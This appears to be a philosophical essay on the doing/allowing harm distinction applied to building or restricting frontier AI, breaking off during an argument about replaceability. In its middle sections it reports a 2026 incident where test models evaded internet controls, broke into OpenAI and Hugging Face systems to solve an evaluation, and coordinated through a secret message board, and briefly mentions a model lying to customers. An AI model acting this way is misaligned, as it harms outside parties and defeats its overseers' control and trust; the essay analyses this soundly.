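# Doing and Allowing in the Dispute over Building or Restricting Frontier AI

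## The dispute over which side is acting

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A man who holds a child's head under water does harm, while a man who walks past a drowning child he could save allows it. Most people think doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, though philosophers disagree about why, where the line runs, and whether the distinction deserves any weight at all. The distinction bears on the argument over frontier AI models (those at or near the highest level of general capability of their time) because the two sides disagree about who is doing something to others.

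On one description, a company is acting by building something that may kill people who had no say in the matter. If it stopped, it would only be refraining from endangering others, which nobody needs special permission to do. On the other description, people are writing software, renting computers and selling a service, as free people do unless someone prevents them. Nobody interferes with anyone until an official orders them to stop. The order is then the act, and its victims are the patients who would have lived if AI had helped to find their medicine in time.

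Both descriptions fit the same facts, but they differ over which conduct counts as background and which as intrusion. Each side concludes from its description that whoever is acting must justify their conduct and the other party need not. That conclusion could be wrong even if the side has correctly identified who is acting.

Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through a learning program, on thousands of specialised chips, until the program can do things such as write, code and plan. Release means letting others use the model, either through a service the developer controls or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware can then run. A voluntary pause is a developer's decision to hold off on training or release for a time. A licence is government permission required before the work may go ahead, and a ban is a prohibition enforced by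 fines, seizures or prison. Licensing rules and bans are restrictions because they stop other people, whereas a voluntary pause stops only the developer who decides on it.

Talk of "sides" also obscures whose conduct is at issue, which may be that of a developer, an employee or a government. The developer is the company and the executives who decide for it. An employee may write the training code without deciding whether to release the model, and can quit. A government can license, ban or fund the work, or leave it alone. An engineer who resigns and a government that imposes a ban have both "stopped AI development" in a loose sense, but the engineer has only withdrawn her own labour, while the government has stopped other people from working.

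### Doing and allowing are not act and omission

An agent does harm by being part of what brings it about, and allows harm by failing to stop a harm that they could have stopped and did not bring about. In both cases, the victim would usually have been fine if the agent had behaved differently, which is why the distinction is hard to state and easily doubted.

A person can do harm, rather than merely allow it, by keeping still. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gives the example of an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. He generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled, although all he did was stay at home. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), by Fiona Woollard, explains the example in terms of causes, with the actor's omission starting a very short chain of events that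 ends in the spoiled performance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the opposite kind of case. A would-be benefactor calls his attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a starving child dies for lack of the money. The benefactor acted when he gave that instruction, yet it seems more natural to say that he let the child die than that he killed the child.

The encyclopedia credits this case to Jonathan Bennett, but his version in *Morality and Consequences* (1980) is milder, and he draws a different lesson from it. Bennett's accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of Bennett's income to pay for a well in an African village, and Bennett phones to forbid it. He counts the call as positive conduct because it is one of the relatively few things he could do at that moment that would stop the payment. Yet nobody, he says, sees any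 moral difference between making the call and never sending the money. He takes this as evidence against the idea that the distinction between "because he did" and "because he didn't" matters morally.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard considers the same kind of case and concludes that there are two distinctions. The first is between action and inaction, and cancelling a payment to a charity is an action. The second is between doing harm and allowing it, and the cancellation counts as allowing harm because the donor only withdraws help. Her reading fits better with how people talk about such cases, but it requires her to explain what the second distinction consists in, and she admits that her explanation is unfinished.

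The main lesson for AI is that counting each side's movements does not show who is doing harm rather than allowing it. A company may have to take many actions to pause, such as shutting down machines and breaking contracts, while an official may stop a company by not signing a form.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other distinctions that get confused with the one between doing and allowing. The most common confusion is with intention. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has killed her, while a relative may deliberately let a child drown for the inheritance. Doing harm also doesn't require certainty that the harm will follow. Someone who slips small doses of poison into a victim's meals kills her if she dies, even if there was a 20% chance that the poison would not work. Nor can "doing" just mean "the one that is wrong", since killing in self-defence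 can be permissible and parents who let their children starve have done something appalling. If "doing" already meant "wrong", nobody could use the label to argue that an action was wrong. Both sides of the AI dispute risk this mistake, because it is easy to decide who is in the wrong first and then classify that side as the one acting.

### Four ways of being connected to a harm

Foot asked how a person is related to the harmful sequence, the chain of events that leads to the harm, rather than whether he moved. A person can be related to it in four ways.

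1. He can initiate the sequence. He puts the poison in the drink.
2. He can sustain it, by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. A fire is dying down and he throws on more wood.
3. He can enable it, by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. He pulls out a plug and the water runs.
4. He can forbear to prevent it. He sees someone walking towards a trap and gives no warning.

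Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it. Foot described the two kinds of allowing in 1967 and added sustaining to her account later.

Bennett tells three stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, John pushes the vehicle and starts it rolling. In the second, it is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away. In the third, it is rolling and there is a loose rock nearby, but John does not put it in the way. Bennett groups the first two stories together because in both the vehicle goes over on account of something John did. Most people, however, say that John "lets" the vehicle go over when he kicks the rock away, which groups the second story with the third. Bennett regards this as a fault in ordinary speech, while Foot's category of enabling accommodates it. Enabling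 is the least settled of the four categories, because a good deal seems to depend on whose rock it was.

Foot also conceded that the scheme does not settle every case. *Killing and Letting Die* describes a lawyers' puzzle in which a man sets off into the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine. Nobody can identify a single fatal sequence and say who started it. Foot thought such cases were infrequent, but they may be more common in an industry where many firms, investors and users contribute to one outcome.

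### What hangs on the label

The four relations matter because of the duties that go with them. A negative duty is a duty not to harm or interfere, such as the duty not to kill or rob. A positive duty is a duty to help, such as the duty to look after one's children or, in a looser sense, to give to charity. Foot held that interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding goods or services from him. She understood interfering as breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one. Initiating a harmful sequence therefore conflicts with a negative duty, while letting one continue usually conflicts only with a positive duty.

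She illustrated the difference with two rescues. In the first, people in a jeep are racing to save five others from the tide when they hear of one man in danger elsewhere. They leave him to die, with regret, and most people think they may. In the second, the man is trapped on the narrow road to the beach, and the jeep is the only danger to him. They may not drive over him to reach the five, even though one person would die and five would live in either case.

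She added that this holds even when nobody wants the death. Suppose we could make something that saves many lives, but making it would release fumes that we know will kill one person nearby. We are not permitted to make it, even though we don't intend his death. Philosophers call this kind of prohibition, which holds even when the harm would produce a somewhat better outcome, a constraint. Critics of the AI companies understandably want the companies to fall under a constraint, and a company would understandably rather deny that it does. But the company can also appeal to a negative duty, because others ought not to interfere with it, and a ban is clearly interference.

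Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the same asymmetry by appealing to rights. He argued that if others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he has no real say over his own body, which in effect belongs to the community. For his body to be his own, his right against harm must be able to hold even when others' needs are greater. Frances Howard-Snyder replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would protect people's say just as well. Her reply exposes a gap in Quinn's argument, which shows that some rights must take priority but not that these must be rights against harm.

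Quinn's asymmetry is that doing harm needs stronger justification than allowing the same harm, other things being equal. He was careful not to infer that someone who does harm without adequate reasons is more to blame than someone who allows it without adequate reasons. In his example, the police need less justification to enter a house than a private citizen does, so a householder's right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Blame depends much more on motive and on the harm that the agent expected. So someone could hold that an AI developer does harm, and therefore needs strong reasons, while thinking its staff better people than the officials who allowed it out of laziness.

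### The two men in the bathroom

The best-known attack on the moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing is James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Rachels criticized an American Medical Association statement that condemned mercy killing but permitted doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of the dying. The association thought it mattered a great deal whether a doctor killed a patient or let him die. Rachels set out to test this with two cases that differ only in that respect.

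Smith stands to inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. He slips into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath and drowns him. Jones also stands to inherit if his cousin dies, and he slips into the bathroom planning to drown him. As Jones enters, the boy hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his doing anything.

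Smith killed and Jones let die, but Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better. He argues that if letting die were in itself less bad than killing, it would count for something in Jones's defense that he only stood there, and it doesn't. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. He thinks real killings usually strike us as worse because of what tends to come with them, such as a murderer's greed. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he later stated outright that letting die is just as bad as killing.

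Few people see a moral difference between Smith and Jones, and the replies mostly grant this. Quinn's reply follows from what he said about blame. Neither man has any justification, so they are equally bad, and comparing them cannot show whether one would have needed a stronger justification than the other. Foot's answer is similar. Jones violated a positive duty to save the child, about as strict as such duties get, and Smith violated a negative duty. The two wrongs can be equally grave in the bathroom even though, on the road to the beach, the positive duty gives way to the negative one.

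Shelly Kagan criticized the form of the argument, although he is himself a critic of the distinction. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. According to Kagan, this presupposes that the moral standing of an act is a sum, with each factor adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If factors can multiply or otherwise interact, one of them may count for nothing in one setting and for a great deal in another. Another problem is that someone can build an equally careful pair in which the killing does seem far worse. By the same reasoning, that pair would prove that the difference does matter, which contradicts Rachels's conclusion.

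Frances Kamm doubted the intuition itself. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones, in which case there was a difference between them all along. Scott Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and could let him drown, but kills him anyway. Hill judges him worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the badness of killing explains why. Many readers will find the judgments behind these two replies less convincing than Rachels's original one, and Hill's third man may seem worse only because he is so keen to kill. Quinn's and Kagan's replies need no such judgments, and they are enough to block the inference from Rachels's bathroom case to every case. They do not show that the distinction matters in any given case, though Foot never claimed that it always does.

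### Why a consequentialist shrugs

A consequentialist holds that conduct is right or wrong according to how good its results are compared with those of the agent's other options. On that view doing harm is no worse than allowing the same harm, so knowing which side in the AI dispute is acting doesn't help decide which side is right. Someone who dies because a model went wrong counts the same as someone who dies because a medicine came late. People who agree on this principle can still disagree about what it leaves to be settled, which is how many people each choice would harm, how likely the harm is and how soon it would come.

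Bennett argued for this neutrality with another pair of stories about the village and its well. In the first, he could pay for the well with a tenth of his income, and does not. In the second, he is about to lose a tenth of his income, and can make up the loss by going to court to claim a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. The cost to him and the loss to the villagers are the same in both. Bennett invites his audience to raise and lower the stakes equally in both stories and see whether their verdicts ever differ. Many will agree that if going to court is disgraceful, keeping the money is equally so. A defender of the distinction can answer that the lawsuit only gets Bennett something to which he has a claim, which is very different from driving over a man on a road.

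The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, there should be no objection to bombing innocent civilians wherever that would lower the death toll of a war, and there should be an outcry over the millions of children whose deaths from malnutrition and measles we fail to prevent. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard says that without the distinction we would have to revise ordinary morality in one of two ways: either we may kill to protect our personal projects, or we must sacrifice constantly to save strangers. Consequentialists generally accept the second and say that ordinary morality demands too little. That position is consistent, but hardly anyone in the AI dispute who complains that the other side "is the one acting" can be holding it, because the complaint has force only if doing harm is worse than allowing it.

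### Both sides may be acting

Those who do give weight to the distinction between doing and allowing harm need to examine the developer's conduct and the government's separately, because both parties could be doing harm, to different people. If developers do harm by training and releasing a dangerous model, because they gamble with other people's lives, a ban could still be harmful, and the government that imposes it could be doing that harm rather than merely allowing it. If a ban kills people, as its opponents say, the developer could still be doing harm by releasing the model.

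Even if we correctly identified whether each side does or allows harm, we still wouldn't know which side owes reasons. A side may owe a justification, meaning reasons strong enough to make its conduct permissible, or it may bear the burden of proof, meaning it must supply the evidence and loses the argument if that evidence falls short. A developer might have an excellent justification for doing harm, while a government might have none for allowing it, just as Jones had none for allowing his cousin to drown.

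## Whether training and releasing a model counts as doing harm

In July 2026, harm came from an AI model that its developer had not released. People who accuse AI developers of endangering others usually have release in mind. In their view, when a company releases a model, any harm that follows is the company's doing.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible. The models were apparently looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI described them as acting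 only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

OpenAI could have gone wrong at several points before any release. It trained the models and started the tests, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A promise never to release the models would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

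A model can harm people in three ways. In misbehaviour, the model does something its developer did not want, as happened in July. In misuse, a user has the model do something harmful. In failure to withdraw, the developer learns that a model already in use is dangerous and leaves it running. Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, and these tests give the most conflicting results for failure to withdraw.

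### Taking the developer out of the story

The simplest test for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, in Shelly Kagan's version as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives it, is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. This works in plain cases. If a man pushes a swimmer under, the swimmer would have lived had the man never been born, whereas if he only watches the swimmer drown, the swimmer would have drowned anyway.

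Kagan himself gives a counterexample to this test. A younger prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now the king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. Had the king never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and had enough to eat, so by this test the king does harm, even though he clearly only lets his brother die.

The words "better off" cause a separate problem. In another of Kagan's cases, a king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She is better off than she would have been without him, but he has still wounded her. Woollard suggests asking instead whether the particular harm would have occurred without the agent. This correction matters for AI companies because they often point to the good they do overall. If a company's model detects a woman's cancer and later leaks her medical records, she may be glad on balance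 that the company exists, but that doesn't show that the company never harmed her.

One repair, similar to a proposal by the philosopher Alan Donagan, asks what would have happened if the agent had been absent or temporarily unable to act. This gives the right answer about the king, since his brother would have starved even if the king had been in a trance. Jonathan Bennett offered a counterexample in which a man called Henry feels his hand about to jerk in a spasm and hit an alarm button, and holds his hand still. The alarm would have gone off if Henry had been unconscious, so on Donagan's test he keeps the alarm silent, though it seems more natural to say he merely refrains from setting it off. All these tests also go wrong when a second assassin is waiting to shoot if the first does not.

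The two versions of the test can give opposite answers about the same conduct by a developer. Suppose a company releases a model in March and learns in June that it is dangerous. If the company had never existed, there would have been no model and no harm. If its whole staff had fallen into a trance in June, the harm would still have happened, at least if the model could run without them. Anyone using the test therefore has to specify which period of the company's conduct they are asking about.

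Classifying the company's conduct as "allowing" would not show that it bears no responsibility. Bennett thought only confused thinking could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". Unlike a company in a trance, a company that is awake in June has chosen to leave the model on.

### Quinn's passenger

On Warren Quinn's account, a person does harm when his most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows harm when it is a failure to act. If he contributes in several ways, the most direct contribution is the one that most directly explains the harm. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other.

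A mountain rescuer driving two injured men to hospital passes a third man lying in the path of a rolling boulder. Driving is an action, but it bears on the third man's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not stop. His failure to stop is the more direct contribution, so on Quinn's account he allows the death. If he shoves the boulder off the road and onto the man, the shove is the most direct contribution and he does harm. Bennett complained that Quinn's account relies on our already knowing which behaviour counts as action. Quinn gives no principled reason why shoving the boulder shouldn't count as failing to leave it where it was.

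Quinn added that someone can do harm through an object he controls, even by sitting still. Suppose a train is carrying a man towards five people he can save from death, and he sees someone trapped on the track ahead. If he pulled the cord to stop the train, he would reach the five too late, so he sits still and the train crushes the trapped person. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because he controls the train and wants it to go on. If he had left the cord alone for some other reason, and would not have minded another passenger pulling it, Quinn thinks he would only have let the person die.

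In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard accepts that people can do harm through an object while sitting still, but she doubts that control and intention explain why. Suppose a log is rolling towards my enemy, and I could stop it with a stone but let it hit him because I want him hurt. I may be behaving very badly, but I do not seem to be doing the harm. Now suppose the car I am driving skids towards a pedestrian, and I am too frightened to swerve. I do not intend the harm, yet I do it, because people treat the car as an extension of my body.

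A defender of Quinn could reply that I never controlled the log in the way the passenger controlled the train, because being able to stop something is a weaker relation than having it carry you where you want to go. The case of the skidding car is harder for the defender to answer, and it matters more for AI because developers mostly do not intend the harm their models cause.

### Counting the ways to move

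Bennett proposed distinguishing doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways a person could have moved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, his relevance to it is positive in Bennett's terms, which roughly means that he does it. If most would have led to the harm, his relevance is negative, and he allows it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because the slug would have survived almost anything else he might have done. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows it to die, because the slug would have died whether he sang, sat down or walked away.

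Quinn replied with two cases. In one, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill, unless Henry moves and disturbs the dust. Most things Henry could do would save Bill, so if Henry stays still, on Bennett's count he kills Bill, though most people would say he lets Bill die. In the other case, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. Almost everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so if he waves an arm and sets off the bomb, on Bennett's count he only allows the death.

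The difference affects what Henry may do. It seems permissible for him to let the dust settle if he has to stay still to save five other people, but not to set off the detector to save five.

Bennett answered that we wrongly assume stillness never produces anything interesting because it so rarely does. He described someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates. That person does harm by sitting still, which makes Bennett's verdict about the dust easier to accept. The example gives less support to his verdict about the motion detector, because someone who waves his arm and blows Bill up has killed him, however few other movements he could have made.

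Bennett thought the distinction between doing and allowing had no moral weight in itself. In his view, killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. When most of the ways a person could behave lead to the harm, avoiding it tends to take some effort.

### Woollard's chain of facts

Woollard returns to Philippa Foot's idea of a harmful sequence and asks whether a fact about someone's behaviour is part of that sequence or only a condition for it. Her answer, as Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, is that only a substantial fact can be part of the sequence. Positive facts, such as that the car rolled downhill, are substantial, but negative facts, such as that the actor did not turn up, are substantial only if they go against what people normally take for granted. An agent does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts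 leads from their behaviour to the harm, and allows harm when a non-substantial fact breaks the chain.

In Bennett's example of a vehicle on a slope, John does harm if he pushes the vehicle, because a chain of positive facts runs from the push to the crash. If he instead kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, he allows the crash, because the kick leads to the crash only through the absence of the rock, which is an ordinary negative fact. But if the person in the vehicle owned the rock and had put it there for protection, Woollard counts its absence as substantial, so John does harm by removing it.

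Blair's main worry is that Woollard's account makes the difference between doing and allowing harm depend on what people take for granted. If a man secretly sucks the oxygen out of a house, its absence is surprising enough to count as a substantial fact, so on Woollard's account he kills the person inside. But in a war zone where bombs that burn up the oxygen have fallen for years, nobody is surprised when the oxygen is gone. The account would then imply that the bomber merely allows people to suffocate, which is absurd.

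Blair also describes a push that sets a car rolling and triggers a landslide, which sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car at the cliff. The rock belonged to nobody in particular, so its absence should break the chain, yet whoever pushed the car has obviously killed the driver. Woollard suggested to Blair that this differs from kicking a rock away, because the death would still have depended on the push if someone else had moved the rock. Blair replies that a stabbing kills by stopping the flow of blood, and if the flow had stopped for some other reason, the death would not have depended on the stabbing. Yet stabbing someone in the heart is a very clear case of doing harm.

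### The verdicts on a developer

None of these accounts is free of trouble, so it matters whether they agree. The table applies each of them to the three routes.

| Account | Misbehaviour | Misuse | Failure to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan's test: no agent, no harm? | Doing | Doing, if the user needed this developer's model | Doing |
| Quinn: most direct contribution | Probably doing | Doing, read literally | Allowing, unless the developer wants the conduct that harms |
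| Bennett: most ways of moving | Doing | Doing, if the user needed this developer's model | Allowing if the model runs by itself, doing if people must keep it going |
| Woollard: chain of substantial facts | Doing | Doing, read literally | Allowing, unless people take withdrawal for granted |

Misbehaviour is the easiest route to classify. If OpenAI had never existed, its models would not have broken into Hugging Face, which points to doing. Bennett's count also points to doing, because very few of the ways OpenAI's staff could have moved that July would have started a cyberattack test on those models. On Woollard's account, the chain consists of positive facts: staff started the test, the models found flaws, and the models entered another company's systems. Any defences the models disabled there belonged to Hugging Face, so their absence would not break the chain.

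Quinn's account is less clear. OpenAI contributed to the break-in through an action, starting the tests, and an omission, failing to isolate the models properly. Each helps to explain the harm independently of the other, so his definition gives no way to rank them. "Doing" is still the better reading, because someone who lights a bonfire and leaves it unwatched has burned down the neighbour's shed if the fire spreads to it.

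Training a model contributes to harm less directly than running it does. A trained model sitting unused on a disk doesn't break into any computer system. On Woollard's account, training can still be part of the sequence that leads to harm if harm eventually follows, but this doesn't mean that training alone harms anyone.

When someone misuses a model, all four accounts suggest that the developer who released it does the harm rather than allows it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Releasing a model is an action, and few of the ways the developer could have moved would have amounted to releasing it. A chain of positive facts runs from the release through the user's instructions to the attack. If the user could have got the same help elsewhere, though, Kagan's test and Bennett's count no longer clearly point to doing. Also, none of the accounts has a rule for cases where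 another person freely decides to cause the harm, since the philosophers developed them mostly from examples involving one person and a boulder. Read literally, they would also imply that the chip manufacturer does the harm, and Kagan's test would imply that the user's mother does too. Anyone who claims that the developer does the harm in misuse cases therefore needs a further argument about when another person's choice interrupts the chain.

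Blair discusses a case from Woollard's book that comes close to such an argument. A woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals it, cannot stop on a hill, and dies. She seems to have done harm even though he chose to steal the car, so another person's wrongful choice does not always absolve the person who supplied the means. But the thief did not know about the brakes, whereas someone who asks a model for help with an attack knows what he is asking for and gets it. The developer most like the woman is one who sells a model with a hidden defect, such as an office assistant that obeys instructions a stranger has planted in an email.

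Blair then changes the story so that missing brake cables are common and thieves know it. He argues that, on Woollard's account, the woman would then merely allow the thief to die. If the same reasoning held for AI, developers could turn doing harm into allowing it by collectively lowering their standards, since a missing safeguard would no longer surprise anyone. Woollard could reply that releasing a dangerous model is also a positive act, whatever people expect of safeguards.

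Foot uses "enabling" to mean removing an obstacle, which is narrower than the everyday sense in which people often say that a developer "enabled" an attack. Removing a filter that had made the model refuse attackers comes much closer to enabling in Foot's sense than giving someone a tool, which doesn't count because it removes no obstacle.

The accounts give different answers when a developer fails to withdraw a model. Kagan's test still classes this as doing, because without the developer there would be no model to withdraw, but for the same reason it does not distinguish leaving a model on from releasing it. Quinn would normally class leaving it on as inaction, but would make an exception if the developer resembled the passenger, who wanted the movement that killed. Most developers are unlike the passenger, because they would be happy for a dangerous model to stop doing damage and keep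 earning money. A company whose sales model earns its money by lying to customers is more like the passenger, because the lies bring in the revenue.

Bennett's answer depends on whether the company has built the model to keep running by default. If it runs until somebody stops it, most of the movements the staff could make would leave it running, so they allow the harm. If it shuts down every Friday unless an executive renews it, very few movements would keep it running, so the executive who renews it does the harm. A developer could then avoid being classed as doing harm by choosing the more dangerous default. That is a good reason not to use Bennett's count of movements to settle a company's obligations, and he never meant it to decide what anyone is obliged to do.

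On Woollard's account, the fact that nobody switched the model off is a negative fact, so it breaks the chain leading to the harm unless people take withdrawal for granted, as an audience takes it for granted that an actor will appear. If everyone came to rely on developers in this way to withdraw dangerous models, a developer who failed to do so could count as doing harm.

### A train, a car or an agent

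All of this assumes that the model is a tool the developer uses. But a system that chooses its own steps might be an agent, in which case the system, rather than the developer, would have done the harm.

OpenAI's models resembled Quinn's train in that OpenAI chose the destination, which was to pass the test. They differed in almost every other respect. OpenAI did not choose the route or want the break-in, and it learned late that its own models were responsible. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Until then, it was like a passenger who cannot deliberately decline to pull the cord because he does not know that anyone is on the track. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure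 of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers want) as of security.

Woollard's skidding car fits better, since the driver does harm without intending it. But she thinks we judge drivers confidently because ordinary cars are familiar, and nobody relates to a driverless car in quite the way a driver relates to an ordinary one. The philosophers she discusses disagree about whether such a machine is an agent. Talbot and his co-authors say it isn't, because acting for reasons requires beliefs or desires, and those require consciousness. They think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than people. Christian List thinks a machine can have beliefs and intentions in the way a company can, and might even become morally responsible. Sven Nyholm thinks much depends on design. If people can adjust a machine and switch it off, its agency is supervised, and we can hold its supervisors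 responsible roughly as we do in a human hierarchy.

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard holds that the constraint against doing harm applies to driverless cars, but she does not choose between ways of applying it. One option she describes is to treat the designer, owner or user as doing what the car does. Another is to apply the constraint to the car's own behaviour, even if the car is not strictly an agent. If a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped, it ought to stop, just as a human driver ought to, even though the passenger will die. Woollard adds that the precise form of the constraint remains unsettled.

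This is good evidence that the pedestrian deserves protection, but it doesn't establish who does the harm when the car fails to stop. Talbot and his co-authors find it hard to see how deploying a machine designed to kill someone is less wrong than killing her oneself. That doesn't settle the case of a developer who never asked for a break-in but failed to train the model not to attempt one. Woollard notes that it isn't clear whether their view covers such failures.

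She suspects there may be no single correct answer, and that we may need a convention, chosen partly for its practical and moral consequences. She says that once we have one, the constraint really applies, as it does to drivers now. That may be right, but it limits what a critic of developers can prove in the meantime. If we adopt the convention because we have already decided that developers should answer for their models, we cannot then cite their "doing harm" as an independent reason to hold them answerable.

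Her account does weaken one defence of a machine that fails to help. On her view, people may often allow harm because their bodies and belongings would not really be theirs if anyone in need could claim them. A driverless car has no such claim to its own body. An empty car might therefore have to block a crash, even if that meant being damaged, when we could not demand the same of a human driver. Programmers already have to decide how the car will respond, and programming it to help need not burden them more than programming it to stay out, though technical difficulty or legal risk could still make the requirement too demanding. So a developer whose model detects that a user is in danger and does nothing can argue that it could not build a reliable response, but not that the model had a right to stay out.

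### Leaving the poison in the teapot

A developer that could withdraw a dangerous model but does not is in a different position from a stranger, because the developer released the model. Philosophers call such conduct letting oneself do harm. Ingmar Persson imagines someone who feels a spasm starting in her finger, which is on the trigger of a gun. If she does not suppress it, the gun will fire and kill a man. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of a slower case from Jason Hanna, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him.

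If she says nothing, she is letting this morning's poisoning become a killing rather than poisoning him a second time. Hanna shows how strange her position is by giving her other things to do.

Suppose she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn the man, even though it is normally better to save five than one, because he is about to die of her poison. So she is not a mere bystander. Suppose instead that five people are about to drink from the pot, and she can reach them only by driving over an unconscious stranger on a mountain path. It seems that she may not drive over the stranger. But if failing to warn the five were as hard to justify as killing them, driving over the stranger would be the lesser wrong, because it would kill one rather than five. Letting oneself do harm therefore seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm, but easier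 to justify than doing it.

A company that discovers its released model is helping people commit serious crimes should have its engineers stop that model before they work on a product that would do somewhat more good elsewhere. But it may not use every possible means to stop the model. If customers have copies on their own machines, breaking into those machines to delete them would be a new intrusion, which the company's earlier mistake would not excuse.

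Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* that an institution can let itself do harm through its past actions even after its members have changed. A city council that bought cheap, faulty switchboards for its railway years ago lets itself do harm if it refuses to replace them, even if the councillors are different. A campaign group that had no part in the purchase but could have pressed the council to act only allows the harm. Likewise, an AI company can let itself do harm through a model it released, even if the people who approved the release have left. A rival laboratory or outside researcher who learns that the model is dangerous may have a duty to speak up, but if they stay silent they only allow the harm, because they did not release the model.

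Persson suspects that giving so much weight to having created the danger oneself is "moral self-indulgence", a concern for one's own record that victims have no reason to share. Unruh explores a better explanation, based on what the victims are owed: people who wrong others by exposing them to danger owe those particular people protection. This may not cover every case, though. Unruh also says that the poisoner ought to warn the man even if she hid the poison in the only place safe from a madman who wanted it. In that case she may not have wronged anyone by hiding it. The same may be true of a developer that released a model after careful tests and was unlucky. Most people would still expect the developer to act first, but that expectation needs a different justification.

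The warning signs at OpenAI show that a developer can let itself do harm before release too. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the break-in emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios describes both signs that OpenAI missed and signs it failed to act on. The difference matters because someone who has forgotten that she poisoned the tea is in a different position from someone who remembers and keeps quiet. There is little outside evidence about what OpenAI knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request. Their report concentrates on how the models used a secret message board to collaborate. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out what the company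 knew in May and June.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can switch it off, but it cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights and others have copied them. Because withdrawal is then impossible, not withdrawing the model does not count as a failure to act, and the final column of the table does not apply. The decision to publish therefore carries the moral weight that a later decision might have shared.

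Unruh discusses a structurally similar choice, based on another of Hanna's cases. A woman has started something that will kill five people. Pressing one button will save them but kill somebody else. Pressing a second button soon afterwards will cancel both effects, so the one lives and the five die. Unruh adds a third button, which the woman can press in advance to disable the second. If people ought to reverse a wrong decision when they can, it seems they ought not to destroy their power to reverse it. But if cancelling would itself be wrong, because it would put the five back in danger, destroying that power may be permissible.

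People who publish weights can use the second half of that reasoning. Patients and small businesses may come to depend on a model, and if taking it away from them would be wrong, it is good that nobody can. But the woman in Hanna's example knows exactly what each button does, while a developer has to decide whether to give up its power to withdraw the model before it has seen what users will do with it. The developer would need to be confident that it will never have a good enough reason to want that power back.

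A developer still has some duties after it publishes a model's weights. The woman who can no longer get the tea back can still shout a warning. Similarly, a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its published weights can still tell people about it and help likely targets defend themselves. It owes them more help than a stranger does, because it released the model.

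## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

A developer that has released a dangerous model can reply that somebody else would have released one anyway. This reply depends on replaceability, the claim that someone else would do the same thing if the agent did not.

A version of this reasoning led to the founding of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained it in two essays in the autumn of 2026. Stated as an argument about harm, it has three premises and a conclusion.

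1. Many others can build powerful AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes "a world with a sizable number of actors" able to do so.
2. Staying out would not stop them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".
3. The company would build it more safely than they would, and would draw them towards safer habits. Amodei says the idea was to "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.
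4. So by building, the company does no harm, or less than it would do by staying out.

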